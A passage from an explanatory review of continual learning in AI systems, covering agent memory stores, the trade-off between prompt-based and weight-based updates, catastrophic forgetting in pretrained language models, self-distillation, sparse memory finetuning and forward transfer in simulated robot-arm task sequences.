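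The harness or the agent then has to find the right entries for a new task. One common method uses a neural network to turn each entry and the new task into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then returns the entries whose lists are closest to the task's. If the entries are past cases, the agent can use case-based reasoning, in which it retrieves a similar case, adapts the old solution, checks the result and stores the new case. It should also revise or delete entries that turn out to be wrong.

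Developers can set fixed rules for these steps, let the model decide as it goes, or train a separate policy for them. In current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex, developers set up the workflow for memories and skills, and the agent chooses within it what to keep and reuse.

Suppose an agent files customs declarations for a furniture importer. The customs office rejects a declaration because the weights are too high. The agent finds that the supplier lists weights in pounds, converts them to kilograms and resubmits the form, which the office accepts. It saves a record of the case, the fact about the supplier, and a short program that does the conversion.

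In April, a new session starts with the same model, whose weights contain nothing from March. The harness searches for the supplier's name and puts the three entries into the context. The agent runs the program, but the total is less than half the shipping company's figure. It checks the invoice, finds that the supplier has switched to kilograms, and corrects the form before submitting it. Then it updates the external memory.

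| Entry | After March | After April |
|---|---|---|
| Past case | Customs rejected weights in pounds; converting them worked | A second case: converting was wrong because the invoice used kilograms |
| Fact | The supplier lists weights in pounds | The supplier used pounds until March and kilograms from April |
| Skill | A program that converts pounds to kilograms | The program reads the unit from the invoice first |

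The system has gone from (θ, s₀) to (θ, s₁) to (θ, s₂), and it should handle either unit in May. But the saved fact nearly caused a new mistake in April, which the agent avoided only because it had another figure to check against.

### When notes suffice and when weights have to change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) tested this view by comparing updates to a prompt with updates to the weights. It defines continual learning as becoming more competent while the world changes, and divides change into two types. Change across space means the model encounters a new domain. Change over time means the task stays the same while particular facts change, a pattern drifts slowly, or the agent's own actions alter its surroundings.

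Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and compared eight methods. Two did not change the weights. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE adds lessons to a playbook and drops others. Four methods, including SDFT and GRPO, changed all the weights. SDFT is a form of distillation in which the model from the previous stage acts as the teacher, and GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. Of the last two, Cartridges compresses text into a small trained component, and In-place TTT compresses it into temporary weight changes.

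| What changed | Test | Updating the prompt or playbook | Updating the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain | Tool use, then finance, then biology | GEPA gained almost 40 percent on finance, then lost nearly all of it | SDFT ended at or above its starting level on all three |
| Particular facts | Monthly changes to Wikipedia | GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | GRPO learned new facts without a matching loss; SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15 |
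| A slow pattern | Predicting share prices from annual reports, year by year | Accuracy on later years fell | SDFT reached about 62 percent on later years; GRPO got worse |
| The agent's surroundings | Linked actions in an email program | On three-step tasks, ACE raised a larger model's success from 32.4 to 46.5 percent | Training on a stronger agent's records raised the small model's success from 0 to 40 percent |

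A playbook helped most clearly in the email program, where each step depended on the one before, as in creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. It improved success at every task length tested, though at ten steps every version almost always failed. Distillation into the weights worked best for new domains and slow patterns, while reinforcement learning had the best balance for changed facts. The paper concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings.

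The result for new domains is weaker evidence against the memory view than it looks. GEPA never changed its model's weights, so the model could not have forgotten anything about finance. Instead, GEPA rewrote the one prompt it carried from stage to stage. An agent that had saved the finance prompt could have loaded it again, as a learner with modulating masks loads an old mask, but none of the eight methods had a searchable store. Similarly, an agent with access to the current Wikipedia could look up a changed fact.

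The share-price test is harder to answer in this way. Each annual report gives a very weak signal, so the model has to combine evidence from many reports into a judgement that would be hard to put into words. GEPA produced general advice about financial analysis that made predictions for later years worse when followed. Cartridges, which freezes the main model and trains only a small added component, stayed at about 55 to 58 percent throughout. Adding trained weights to a frozen model may therefore sometimes be enough where written notes are not.

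The experiments also used a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, which limits what they can establish. *When Memories Get Good* argues that memory has worked poorly so far because models were not intelligent enough to write and use good notes, and that better models will fix this. If so, results from a small model would understate how well the approach works.

### Finite context and missed notes

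The same essay estimates how long a context window would last if a model stored its notes there. Suppose the model has a million-token window and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, it lasts 500 days. By then a new model will probably have come out, and it can compress the notes or move some of them to disk. The author made up the numbers, but they show that the limit depends heavily on how concisely the model writes.

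Text is also a compact way to record work. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* judges today's context windows too short for much continual learning if the history is stored as screenshots. It estimates that context length grows 30-fold a year. Patel's figures imply far slower growth, from 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 to 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, with little change in the two years or so after that. He also pointed to reports that models use very long contexts less well. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer texts, then fit the intermediate results the model keeps for every token into the chips' memory.

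Moving notes to disk removes the limit on storage, but then the agent has to find them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls it functional forgetting when an entry still exists but ranks too low in a search for the agent to see it. If the furniture supplier changed its name, a search for the new name might miss everything stored under the old one. For a note to help, the store has to preserve it, the search has to find it, the model has to use it, and using it has to improve the result. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the note helps only about two times in three. A larger store also contains more outdated and conflicting entries, and some models bring up irrelevant notes just because they are in the context.

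Defenders expect training to reduce these failures. *When Memories Get Good* suggests having one copy of a model write notes after a task, giving them to a new copy, and rewarding the model for how well both perform. The new copy would usually get a similar task but sometimes an unrelated one, so that the model learns when to ignore its notes. A penalty on length would keep the notes short. The author has not tried this, though other researchers have built systems that learn to manage their memory.

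### Can a note pass on a skill?

Patel's best-known objection concerns skills that are hard to describe. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he imagines a student who tries to play the saxophone for the first time and then writes notes for the next student, who has also never played. That student reads the notes, tries, and adds more for a third, but each new student is still a beginner who has read about the saxophone, no matter how many came before.

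The comparison fits less well for work that pretraining already covers. A model that can write programs in dozens of languages is closer to a professional musician reading notes about an unfamiliar orchestra. An agent can also store some skills in its notes as programs, as the Minecraft agent Voyager did, and run them without relearning them. The comparison is stronger for skills that the model lacks and cannot write as code, such as judging what a particular audience will find funny.

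*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* includes a more theoretical objection, which treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The learner starts with a set of possible explanations and uses evidence to choose among them. An explanation that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, so if training left the right idea out of the set, a longer context would not help. The 2026 proofs suggest that the set is very large, at least in mathematics, but a proof consists of steps that mathematicians already accept. It is harder to know whether the set includes the ideas that an entirely new field would need.

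One reply is that AI does not have to learn as people do. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. *When Memories Get Good* likewise argues that people need lasting changes in the brain partly because their working memory is tiny, while a model can hold several books in its context. It expects real gains in intelligence to come from the next model, which developers train in the usual way, and accepts that releasing new models every day or every hour would be functionally the same as continual learning. The view therefore still relies on changing the weights, but only occasionally and with far more data than a single deployment provides.

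Notes and weight updates can also support each other. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes hybrid systems that use the context for immediate adjustments, an external store for durable records, and the weights for skills that have proved stable and useful. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, describes tests of whether a model that has inferred its task from context can make more targeted changes to its weights. Moving knowledge from notes into weights, however, brings back the risk of forgetting that external memory had avoided.

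## How much do large pretrained models forget?

Moving knowledge from notes into weights is risky only if new training still damages old abilities. The classic demonstrations of that damage used small networks that started from random weights. Developers now usually start with a model already trained on a huge range of data and train it further, which they call fine-tuning.

*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) tested whether pretraining reduces forgetting. The image models were pretrained on about 14 million photographs in some 26,000 categories. Each model then learned five CIFAR-10 categories, followed by the other five. While learning the second five, a model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5 percent in accuracy on the first five, and one with 86.7 million weights lost less than half a percent.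 In an earlier study of the same kind of sequence, an ordinary network lost close to 40 percent with no protection against forgetting, 20 percent with EWC and 5 percent with replay.

Larger networks forgot less only if they were pretrained; when trained from scratch, large and small networks forgot about the same amount. Pretrained networks forgot less than those trained from scratch even when the experimenters cut short their training on the first task, so that both had the same accuracy on it before starting the second.

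Pretrained networks may forget less because they keep the representations of different classes further apart. The average overlap between two classes, where 0 means none, was 0.91 for a network trained from scratch and 0.47 for a pretrained network of the same design. Larger pretrained models had even less overlap. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) cites Mehta and colleagues for another explanation, which is that pretraining leaves the weights in a flatter region of the loss, where changing them does less harm.

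Most of these tests used the easy task-incremental scenario, with a separate output layer for each task. The models were also much worse at retaining what they had learned in pretraining. The table shows their accuracy, in percent, on the roughly 26,000 original categories.

| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | After fine-tuning on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 5.7 million weights | 27.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
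| Transformer, 86.7 million weights | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.2 |
| Convolutional network, 62.6 million weights | 44.6 | 20.8 | 0.3 |

The larger transformer again forgot less, but it still lost more than a third of its original accuracy after learning to read house numbers. For a language model, this is the more important kind of forgetting, because most of its value lies in what it learned during pretraining.

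### Size and spare capacity

Later studies disagree about how much size helps. Hou and colleagues cite experiments by Luo and colleagues in which larger language models forgot more during fine-tuning, across sizes from 1 to 7 billion weights. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that the benefit of size depends on how much a network changes its features as it learns, and that longer training can eliminate this benefit.

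*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that forgetting depends mainly on how much room a model has left. A transformer can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. Training a model to a given quality takes the least compute at about 7 to 20 tokens of text per weight. But developers who want a model that needs less compute to run make it smaller and train it for much longer, on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, which can nearly fill it.

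Researchers pretrained small language models with 6 million weights and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on earlier text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Among models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less.

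Ramasesh and colleagues had instead found that longer pretraining reduced forgetting in every image model they tried. However, they measured how well a model retained a small task learned after pretraining, while Marek and colleagues measured how much models near capacity forgot of what they had learned in pretraining. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) gives some support to the capacity explanation. When simple image networks learned something new, the larger ones generally relied less on the units most used for earlier data.

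The amount of new training also affects forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) fine-tuned models from the Pythia family and measured forgetting as a rise in loss. In a model with 160 million weights, loss rose by 3.1 nats, which means the probability the model typically gives the correct next token fell to about a twentieth of what it was. In a model with 12 billion weights, loss rose by 0.10 nats, which means that probability fell by about a tenth. But the larger models had seen far fewer new tokens per weight. *A Deafening Silence* also extended the training and found that forgetting in large models was "deferred rather than absent".

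### Abilities that survive out of reach

Early relearning experiments had already shown that a network can retain knowledge it no longer uses. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that researchers can often still read information about an earlier task from a network's internal activity after its performance on that task has dropped. The damage tends to be worst in the output layers, so retraining only those layers can restore much of the lost ability.

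*A Deafening Silence* also traces forgetting in language models to the output layer, specifically the weights of tokens that never occur in the new data. A change to the optimizer that added no computation reduced forgetting by 39 to 68 percent across seven models, and in most cases it impaired new learning little or not at all.

Changing the prompt can sometimes restore behaviour that a model seems to have lost. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) review several such cases in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. Kotha and colleagues found that lost behaviour returned when prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the model had misidentified the task. Sun and colleagues restored performance by providing partial explanations, and even by adding meaningless text to the end of a prompt. Hou and colleagues describe work by Zheng and colleagues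 on "spurious forgetting", in which a model forgets how to do a task but keeps the underlying knowledge. Freezing the lowest layers during fine-tuning largely prevented it.

Whether a model has erased knowledge or only lost access to it makes no difference to a user who gets a wrong answer. It matters more to a developer, who may be able to restore access with a little retraining but would have to teach erased knowledge again. These studies show only that some abilities that seem lost survive in the weights.

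### How far training moves a model's answers

There are two main ways to fine-tune a language model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains to reproduce answers that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two and found that models trained with reinforcement learning forget much less, even when performance on the new task is the same.

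In one study, researchers trained Qwen 2.5, an open language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Because the result depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, the language model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as it improved on the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, those scores fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops.

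The best predictor of forgetting was how far fine-tuning had moved the model's answers on the new task. The usual measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer y the probability π₀(y) and the fine-tuned model gives it π(y), then:

KL = Σ π₀(y) log( π₀(y) / π(y) )

The sum is over all possible answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues average it over the inputs of the new task. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and large if the new model assigns almost no probability to answers that were likely under the old one.

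Suppose a network sees a picture of a 4 and has to name any even digit. At first it gives 4 a probability of 0.6, 9 a probability of 0.3 and 0 a probability of 0.1. Reinforcement learning rewards both 4 and 0, so it might end with 0.85 on 4, 0.14 on 0 and 0.01 on 9. Supervised training with the label "0" for every even digit might end with 0.98 on 0 and 0.01 on each of the others. Either way the network is right 99 percent of the time, but the KL divergence between its original and final probabilities is 0.78 after reinforcement learning and 3.25 after supervised training.

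Shenfeld and colleagues ran this experiment on a small network that had also learned to recognise clothing, and measured how much of that ability it lost. A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Changes in the weights accounted for only 34 percent, or 58 percent when weighted by the Fisher information that EWC uses. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71 percent.

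Reinforcement learning changes a model's answers less because it starts from answers the model already produces and makes some of them more likely. Supervised training pushes the model toward whatever answers the dataset contains, even if they are very different from its own. The advantage does not depend on penalizing wrong answers, since a version that trained only on the model's own correct answers retained old abilities about as well. It does not depend on having a reward either. In the digit experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the experimenters chose the correct labels closest to the network's original answers.

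Supervised training also changed the model's internal representations more than reinforcement learning did. On random paragraphs from Wikipedia, the similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' representations was 0.56 after supervised training and 0.94 after reinforcement learning, where 1 means identical. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the supervised chemistry training on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, the larger ones started with better general abilities but lost them just as steeply while learning the task.

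They do not know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities. Reinforcement learning is also limited to strengthening answers the model already gives from time to time. A model that has never heard of an event won't guess its details often enough to earn a reward.

### Teaching a model with its own answers

Self-distillation is meant to keep the shift small without a reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in two roles. The teacher sees a question together with an example of a good answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token toward the teacher's. In effect, the model learns to answer without an example the way it already could with one.

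In a test of tool use, the model chose the right action for 42 percent of requests on its own and for all of them when given an example. The model with the example served as the teacher for self-distillation. Its answers were also closer to the original model's than a supervised fine-tuned model's answers were, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. When one model learned chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, it kept its performance on each earlier skill with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost much of that performance once training on the next skill began.

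Self-distillation can also add facts. The experiment used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's pretraining. The table gives the percentage of questions that a model with 7 billion weights then answered correctly.

| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised training on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
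| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| The correct article in the context | 91 | 100 |

An indirect question might be which countries needed international aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. Self-distillation nearly matched a model that was given the article, though the articles totaled only about 200,000 tokens.

Self-distillation relies on the model's ability to learn from examples in its context, which is weaker in small models. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. It took about four times as long to train as supervised fine-tuning, and some forgetting remained. *iSDFT* (2026) describes the original method as the option that most favours new learning, because it moves the student toward the teacher's full answer distribution. The paper proposes a target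 that can limit the teacher's influence.

Generative replay can also work without a separate generator, because a language model can itself produce text much like its training text. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a document, and it wrote passages resembling research abstracts, stories and computer code. They then fine-tuned it on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising changes to its predictions on those passages. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

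The effect of replay text also depends on how developers use it. When Marek and colleagues trained the model in the ordinary way on text from another model's pretraining data, it forgot more than with no replay. The same text worked well when they used it only to keep the model's predictions from changing. In their pretraining experiments, replay reduced forgetting far more than increasing the model's size did, but it could not add capacity to a model that had none left.

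### Changing fewer weights

If new training damages shared weights, changing fewer of them might do less damage. The most common way to do this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each large block of weights W and trains only two thin blocks, B and A, whose product it adds to W. Like the thin blocks in Kushawaha and colleagues' robot network, B and A contain far fewer numbers than W.

The evidence that LoRA reduces forgetting is mixed. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Biderman and colleagues showing that models trained with LoRA forget less but also learn less. Marek and colleagues found that a small language model trained on mathematics with LoRA learned less and forgot more. A low-rank update has few adjustable numbers, but the product BA can still change every weight in the block.

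Lin and colleagues confined learning to a small part of the network instead. They replaced one layer of a language model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. For each token, the model looks up the 32 best-matching slots in each of four parallel searches. Updating every slot it looks up still causes heavy forgetting, because some slots hold general knowledge such as grammar. The program therefore ranks them by a score borrowed from document search:

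score = (share of this batch's lookups that use the slot) × log( (N + 1) / (n + 1) )

N is the number of batches of ordinary text that the program examined beforehand, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. If N is 1,000 and two slots get the same share of lookups in the new batch, a slot used in 9 of the ordinary batches scores about 44 times as high as one used in 900. The program updates only the slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

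In the main test, a model with 1.3 billion weights learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with 500 memory slots allowed to change at each step. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 71 percent for LoRA and 89 percent for training all the weights. The memory method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. Its simpler optimizer accounted for part of the reduction in forgetting, but it also forgot less than the others when all three used the same optimizer.

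The model needs a suitable memory layer, which most existing models lack. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added one to an already trained model with half a billion weights and report that it learned new facts with minimal forgetting. Both studies tested factual knowledge. Lin and colleagues concede that looking facts up in documents is already a natural solution for such tasks. They hope that sparse updates will eventually help with skills such as programming.

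### Twenty invented facts, one after another

O'Neill and colleagues tested the effect of many small updates on a model. They invented facts, most of which contradict ordinary knowledge, and added twenty of them to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a LoRA update and merged it into the weights before starting on the next.

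The experiment compared two kinds of training data. The first repeated the same statement in two formats. The second contained 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge. The model was then tested on new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict scoring required the right conclusion, that the cold would melt the vessel, while lenient scoring also accepted a correct statement of the fact.

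Immediately after learning a fact by repetition, models could often state it but not use it, and lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones. When models learned from varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Eight times as much repetition did not reliably help models use a fact.

The difference was much larger by the end of the sequence, after the twentieth fact, when strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1 percent with repeated statements and 46 percent with varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent. Distillation fell in between, even though it used the varied questions. It retained 13 percent when the teacher wrote the answers in advance and 27 to 31 percent when the student model wrote its own.

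O'Neill and colleagues then tested whether varied examples make a fact more durable or make later training less harmful. They wrote one fact into the model, then ten others, and repeated this for 24 starting facts. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact, in percent.

| Training on the first fact | Ten later facts by repetition | Ten later facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0 | 47.8 |
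| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

How well the model retained a fact depended almost entirely on how it learned later facts. Varied training on the later facts raised retention by an average of 37.6 points, while how the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference.

The model retained traces of some facts it had forgotten. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. They looked at 54 cases, from three runs of the experiment, in which the model had learned a fact by repetition but could no longer use it to answer any question correctly. In the median case, the model kept 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained by learning the fact. For example, if the log-probability had risen from −40 to −10 during learning, later training would have lowered it to −19.3. About 69 percent of the wrong answers in these cases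 contained material from a fact learned later, so newer facts seem to have been crowding out older ones that were still partly present. But the experiment did not show that the model could recover the old answers.

They also added a penalty that pushed each LoRA update into different directions from the earlier ones. This cut the overlap between updates by more than half, but strict accuracy on the harder questions did not clearly improve. It was 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without it.

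Varied examples did not prevent wider damage either. After the model was trained on twenty facts, its average score on a general test of 100 items fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent. Repetition also changed the weights more than varied examples did over the same number of steps. Some of the benefit of variety may therefore come from changing the model less, as the KL results would suggest.

### Small models as evidence about large ones

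The 86.7-million-weight image model that lost less than half a percent learned from thousands of photographs much like those in its pretraining, and had a separate output layer for each task. The language model that retained 1 percent was trained on isolated sentences that contradicted what it had already learned. Forgetting seems to be mild when new training is broad and similar to what the model already does, and severe when it is narrow and very different. The later stages of a language model's training are usually broad, but learning during deployment would often be narrow, because an agent might need to learn from one correction by one user.

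None of these experiments used a model with more than 14 billion weights, and the leading models are far larger. Some of the findings may understate what those models could do, because Qwen3-4B ran with its reasoning mode off and self-distillation outperformed supervised training only in models with more than 3 billion weights. But a large model can also run short of capacity if it trains for long enough.

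Small losses can also add up. If each update removed half a percent of a model's remaining accuracy on old tasks, a hundred updates would leave about 61 percent of it. Replay is the most obvious way to prevent this, but O'Neill and colleagues did not use it in their sequence of facts. Marek and colleagues found that self-generated replay eliminated forgetting, but they tested it on a sequence of only four simple tasks, such as adding numbers and sorting digits, using a model with 2 million weights.

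## Does earlier learning speed up later learning?

A network that forgets nothing may still learn its next task no faster than an untrained network. Some of the most thorough measurements of forward transfer, the effect of earlier learning on later learning, come from experiments with simulated robot arms.

### Twenty robot tasks in a row

In Continual World, a 2021 benchmark, a robot arm hammers a screw, closes a tap, pulls a box with a stick, puts a puck on a shelf and does six other tasks, then repeats all ten. Every task uses the same 12-number format to give the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal. The reward functions guide the arm towards success during training, so finding a first reward is not the main difficulty.

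Wołczyk and colleagues measured transfer between all 100 pairs of tasks and found an average of 0.28, with only a few negative values, most of them small. Transfer depended more on the task the network was learning than on the one it had learned before. For instance, it averaged 0.59 when the network was learning to push a mug backwards, but -0.05 when it was learning to push a puck to a target.

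The benchmark's reference value of 0.46 assumes that each task is learned by fine-tuning from the earlier task that helps it most. For example, pulling the box with a stick is the fifth task in the sequence, and the most helpful of the four before it is hammering, with a transfer of 0.24. When the stick task is repeated later, the most helpful earlier task is the stick task itself, with a transfer of 0.42. A learner that remembered everything useful should at least match 0.46.

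None of the tested methods came close, including those that forgot almost nothing.

| Method | How it protects earlier tasks | Forward transfer | Forgetting | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | It doesn't | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| PackNet | Freezes the weights each task uses | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| A-GEM, a cheaper form of GEM | Corrects steps that conflict with stored examples | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
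| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | −0.17 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Variational continual learning | Penalises changes to a probability distribution over the weights | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | Penalises changes to weights that strongly affect the output | −0.52 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Equal penalty | Penalises changes to all weights alike | −0.71 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Full replay | Trains on all past experience | −1.34 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

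Transfer was lower on the second pass, even though the arm had already practised every task. Between the first ten tasks and the second ten, it fell from 0.32 to 0.08 with fine-tuning, from 0.21 to 0.17 with PackNet, and from about zero to −0.39 with EWC. PackNet's small gain also depended on the order of the tasks. Over 20 random orders of the ten tasks, its transfer averaged −0.04, compared with 0.17 for fine-tuning.

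### Why the protected networks learned slowly

A penalty on weight changes also resists changes that the new task needs. Penalizing all weights equally led to much worse transfer than the more selective EWC. The version of EWC in these tests adds up each weight's importance over all past tasks, so the network's weights become harder to change as the sequence goes on.

The experimenters probably made this worse by picking the penalty strength that gave the highest average success at the end of the sequence. Forgetting an old task lowers that average, but learning a new task slowly doesn't if the network succeeds by its millionth step. For the equal penalty, they chose the strongest value they had tried.

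Forgetting can reduce transfer too. Wołczyk and colleagues built eight sequences of three tasks, A, B and C, in which A was good preparation for C and B was not. Going straight from A to C gave an average transfer of 0.57. With B in between, the average fell to 0.40 with fine-tuning, presumably because the network had lost some of what it learned from A. Protecting what was learned from A reduced average transfer even more, to 0.19 with PackNet, which kept its solution to A intact, and to 0.08 with EWC.

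Full replay did worst, even though it could draw on every step the arm had taken. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains a critic, which estimates the future return of each action, and an actor, the policy, which learns to prefer actions the critic rates highly. Replay probably did worst because it makes the critic keep estimating returns for old tasks as well as the new one, whereas the penalty methods in the table left the critic free to change. When the experimenters applied EWC's penalty to the critic as well, performance dropped sharply.

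### Which part of the learner carries the benefit?

In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) returned to the 100 pairs of tasks and tested transferring the actor, the critic and exploration separately. SAC normally begins a task with 10,000 random actions to collect its first data. To transfer exploration, they let the old policy choose those actions instead.

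| Carried over from the earlier task | Average forward transfer |
|---|---|
| Actor | 0.06 |
| Exploration | 0.09 |
| Critic | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.35 |

The contributions add up. The critic matters most, even though the arm needs only the actor to perform a task, because a critic that already gives sensible estimates can guide a new actor from the start. But the critic has to keep adapting. When the experimenters froze all of it except the output layer, transfer averaged −1.29 and was negative for all 100 pairs. The old critic was useful here only as a starting point, whereas image classifiers can often reuse frozen features.

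Changing how the program explored improved EWC's transfer, even though exploration takes up only 1 percent of the steps in each task. At the start of each task, the program tried every old policy and used the one with the highest return to collect the first data. This raised EWC's transfer over the 20 tasks from −0.14 to 0.28. Choosing among the old policies at random raised it to 0.21, but always using the most recent one did not help. On the ten-task sequence, which has no repeats, trying every policy raised transfer from 0.03 to 0.25. The weight penalty therefore does not fully explain EWC's slow learning, because better early data more than made up for it. PackNet improved only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.23.

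The 2022 study also found a better way to use old data, called behavioural cloning. The program saves a small sample of situations from each task along with the actor's responses, then penalises the actor for departing from those responses. The penalty resembles those in CLEAR and does not apply to the critic. Cloning made no difference to transfer between pairs of tasks, but over ten tasks transfer was 0.41 with cloning and 0.31 with fine-tuning. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the actor may be accumulating knowledge from several tasks and reusing the most relevant parts.

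Their final method, ClonEx-SAC, combines cloning, exploration with the best old policy, and an unrestricted critic. It achieved a transfer of 0.54 on the 20 tasks and a final success rate of 87 percent. Better exploration also raises the reference value to 0.55, so ClonEx-SAC did about as well as fine-tuning from the best single earlier task. That is a large improvement on the 2021 results, but not clear evidence that the arm benefited from combining several tasks.

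### Relabelling old experience for a new goal

Xie and Finn (2021), in *Lifelong Robotic Reinforcement Learning by Retaining Experiences*, used old data to learn new skills, whereas full replay in Continual World used it to maintain old ones. Their robot records the state, action, next state and reward at every step. When a new task arrives, the program recalculates all the old rewards with the new task's reward function, then trains a policy on the relabelled data before the robot moves.

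Once the robot starts practising the new task, the program mixes some of the old data with the new. The old data may be misleading, because a different valve or key responds differently to the same push. A small classifier therefore learns to tell steps in the new task from steps in the old ones, and the program discards old steps that look unlikely in the new task. Without this filter, the robot settled on a worse policy.

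They tested the method on simulated sequences of 10 valve-turning tasks and 16 key-insertion tasks. The table shows the average success rate at the end of each task.

| Method | Steps per task | Valves | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 50,000 | 59% | 52% |
| From scratch | 100,000 | 85% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning the previous weights | 50,000 | 50% | 63% |
| Progressive networks | 50,000 | 74% | 75% |
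| Old data, new weights | 50,000 | 82% | 87% |
| Old data and previous weights | 50,000 | 61% | 62% |

When the robot reused old data, it roughly matched learning from scratch on the valves in half as many steps, and did much better on the keys. Xie and Finn report that reusing old data cut the number of samples needed by more than half overall. Results were worse in both settings when the robot also started from the previous weights. On the valves, fine-tuning without old data did worse than learning from scratch.

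In the valve tasks, for example, some require the robot to turn the valve clockwise and others counterclockwise, so a policy that has learned one direction starts by turning the valve the wrong way when the next task requires the other. The recorded data on how the valve moves when pushed are still correct, and relabelling gives each push the right reward for the new direction.

The method also worked on a real robot arm, which learned ten tasks, such as capping a bottle and inserting a block, with 10,000 steps each. On the nine tasks after the first, the arm finished an average of 0.75 centimetres from its target, compared with 1.83 centimetres when it learned from scratch. The method needs a complete store of past experience and a reward function that can score old states. A robot that only receives rewards live, such as from a person pressing a button, could not relabel its past experience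 this way.

### Two transfer tables that disagree

Malagón and colleagues, who developed self-composing policies, made their own transfer table for the same ten robot tasks. Most of its values are negative, and the reference value is −0.06 instead of 0.46, which means that even fine-tuning from the best earlier task would on average have been slightly worse than starting from scratch. In their full sequence of 20 tasks, fine-tuning scored −0.21 and PackNet −0.67, while self-composing policies scored 0.01.

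The most likely cause is that the Continual World experiments kept the critic from one task to the next, while Malagón and colleagues restarted it for each task. In the 2022 study, carrying over both the actor and the critic gave an average transfer of 0.27, while carrying over only the actor gave 0.06. Restarting the critic would therefore remove most of the positive transfer in the original table.

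It wouldn't turn the remainder negative, so other differences probably contributed:

- Malagón and colleagues used a newer version of the tasks, because the software for the older one was out of date. It describes each scene with 39 numbers instead of 12, and it corrects a flaw that had left some relevant information out of the observations.
- Their networks had two main layers instead of four.
- They averaged each entry in their table over only three runs, so single values are less reliable. The original experiments typically used 20.

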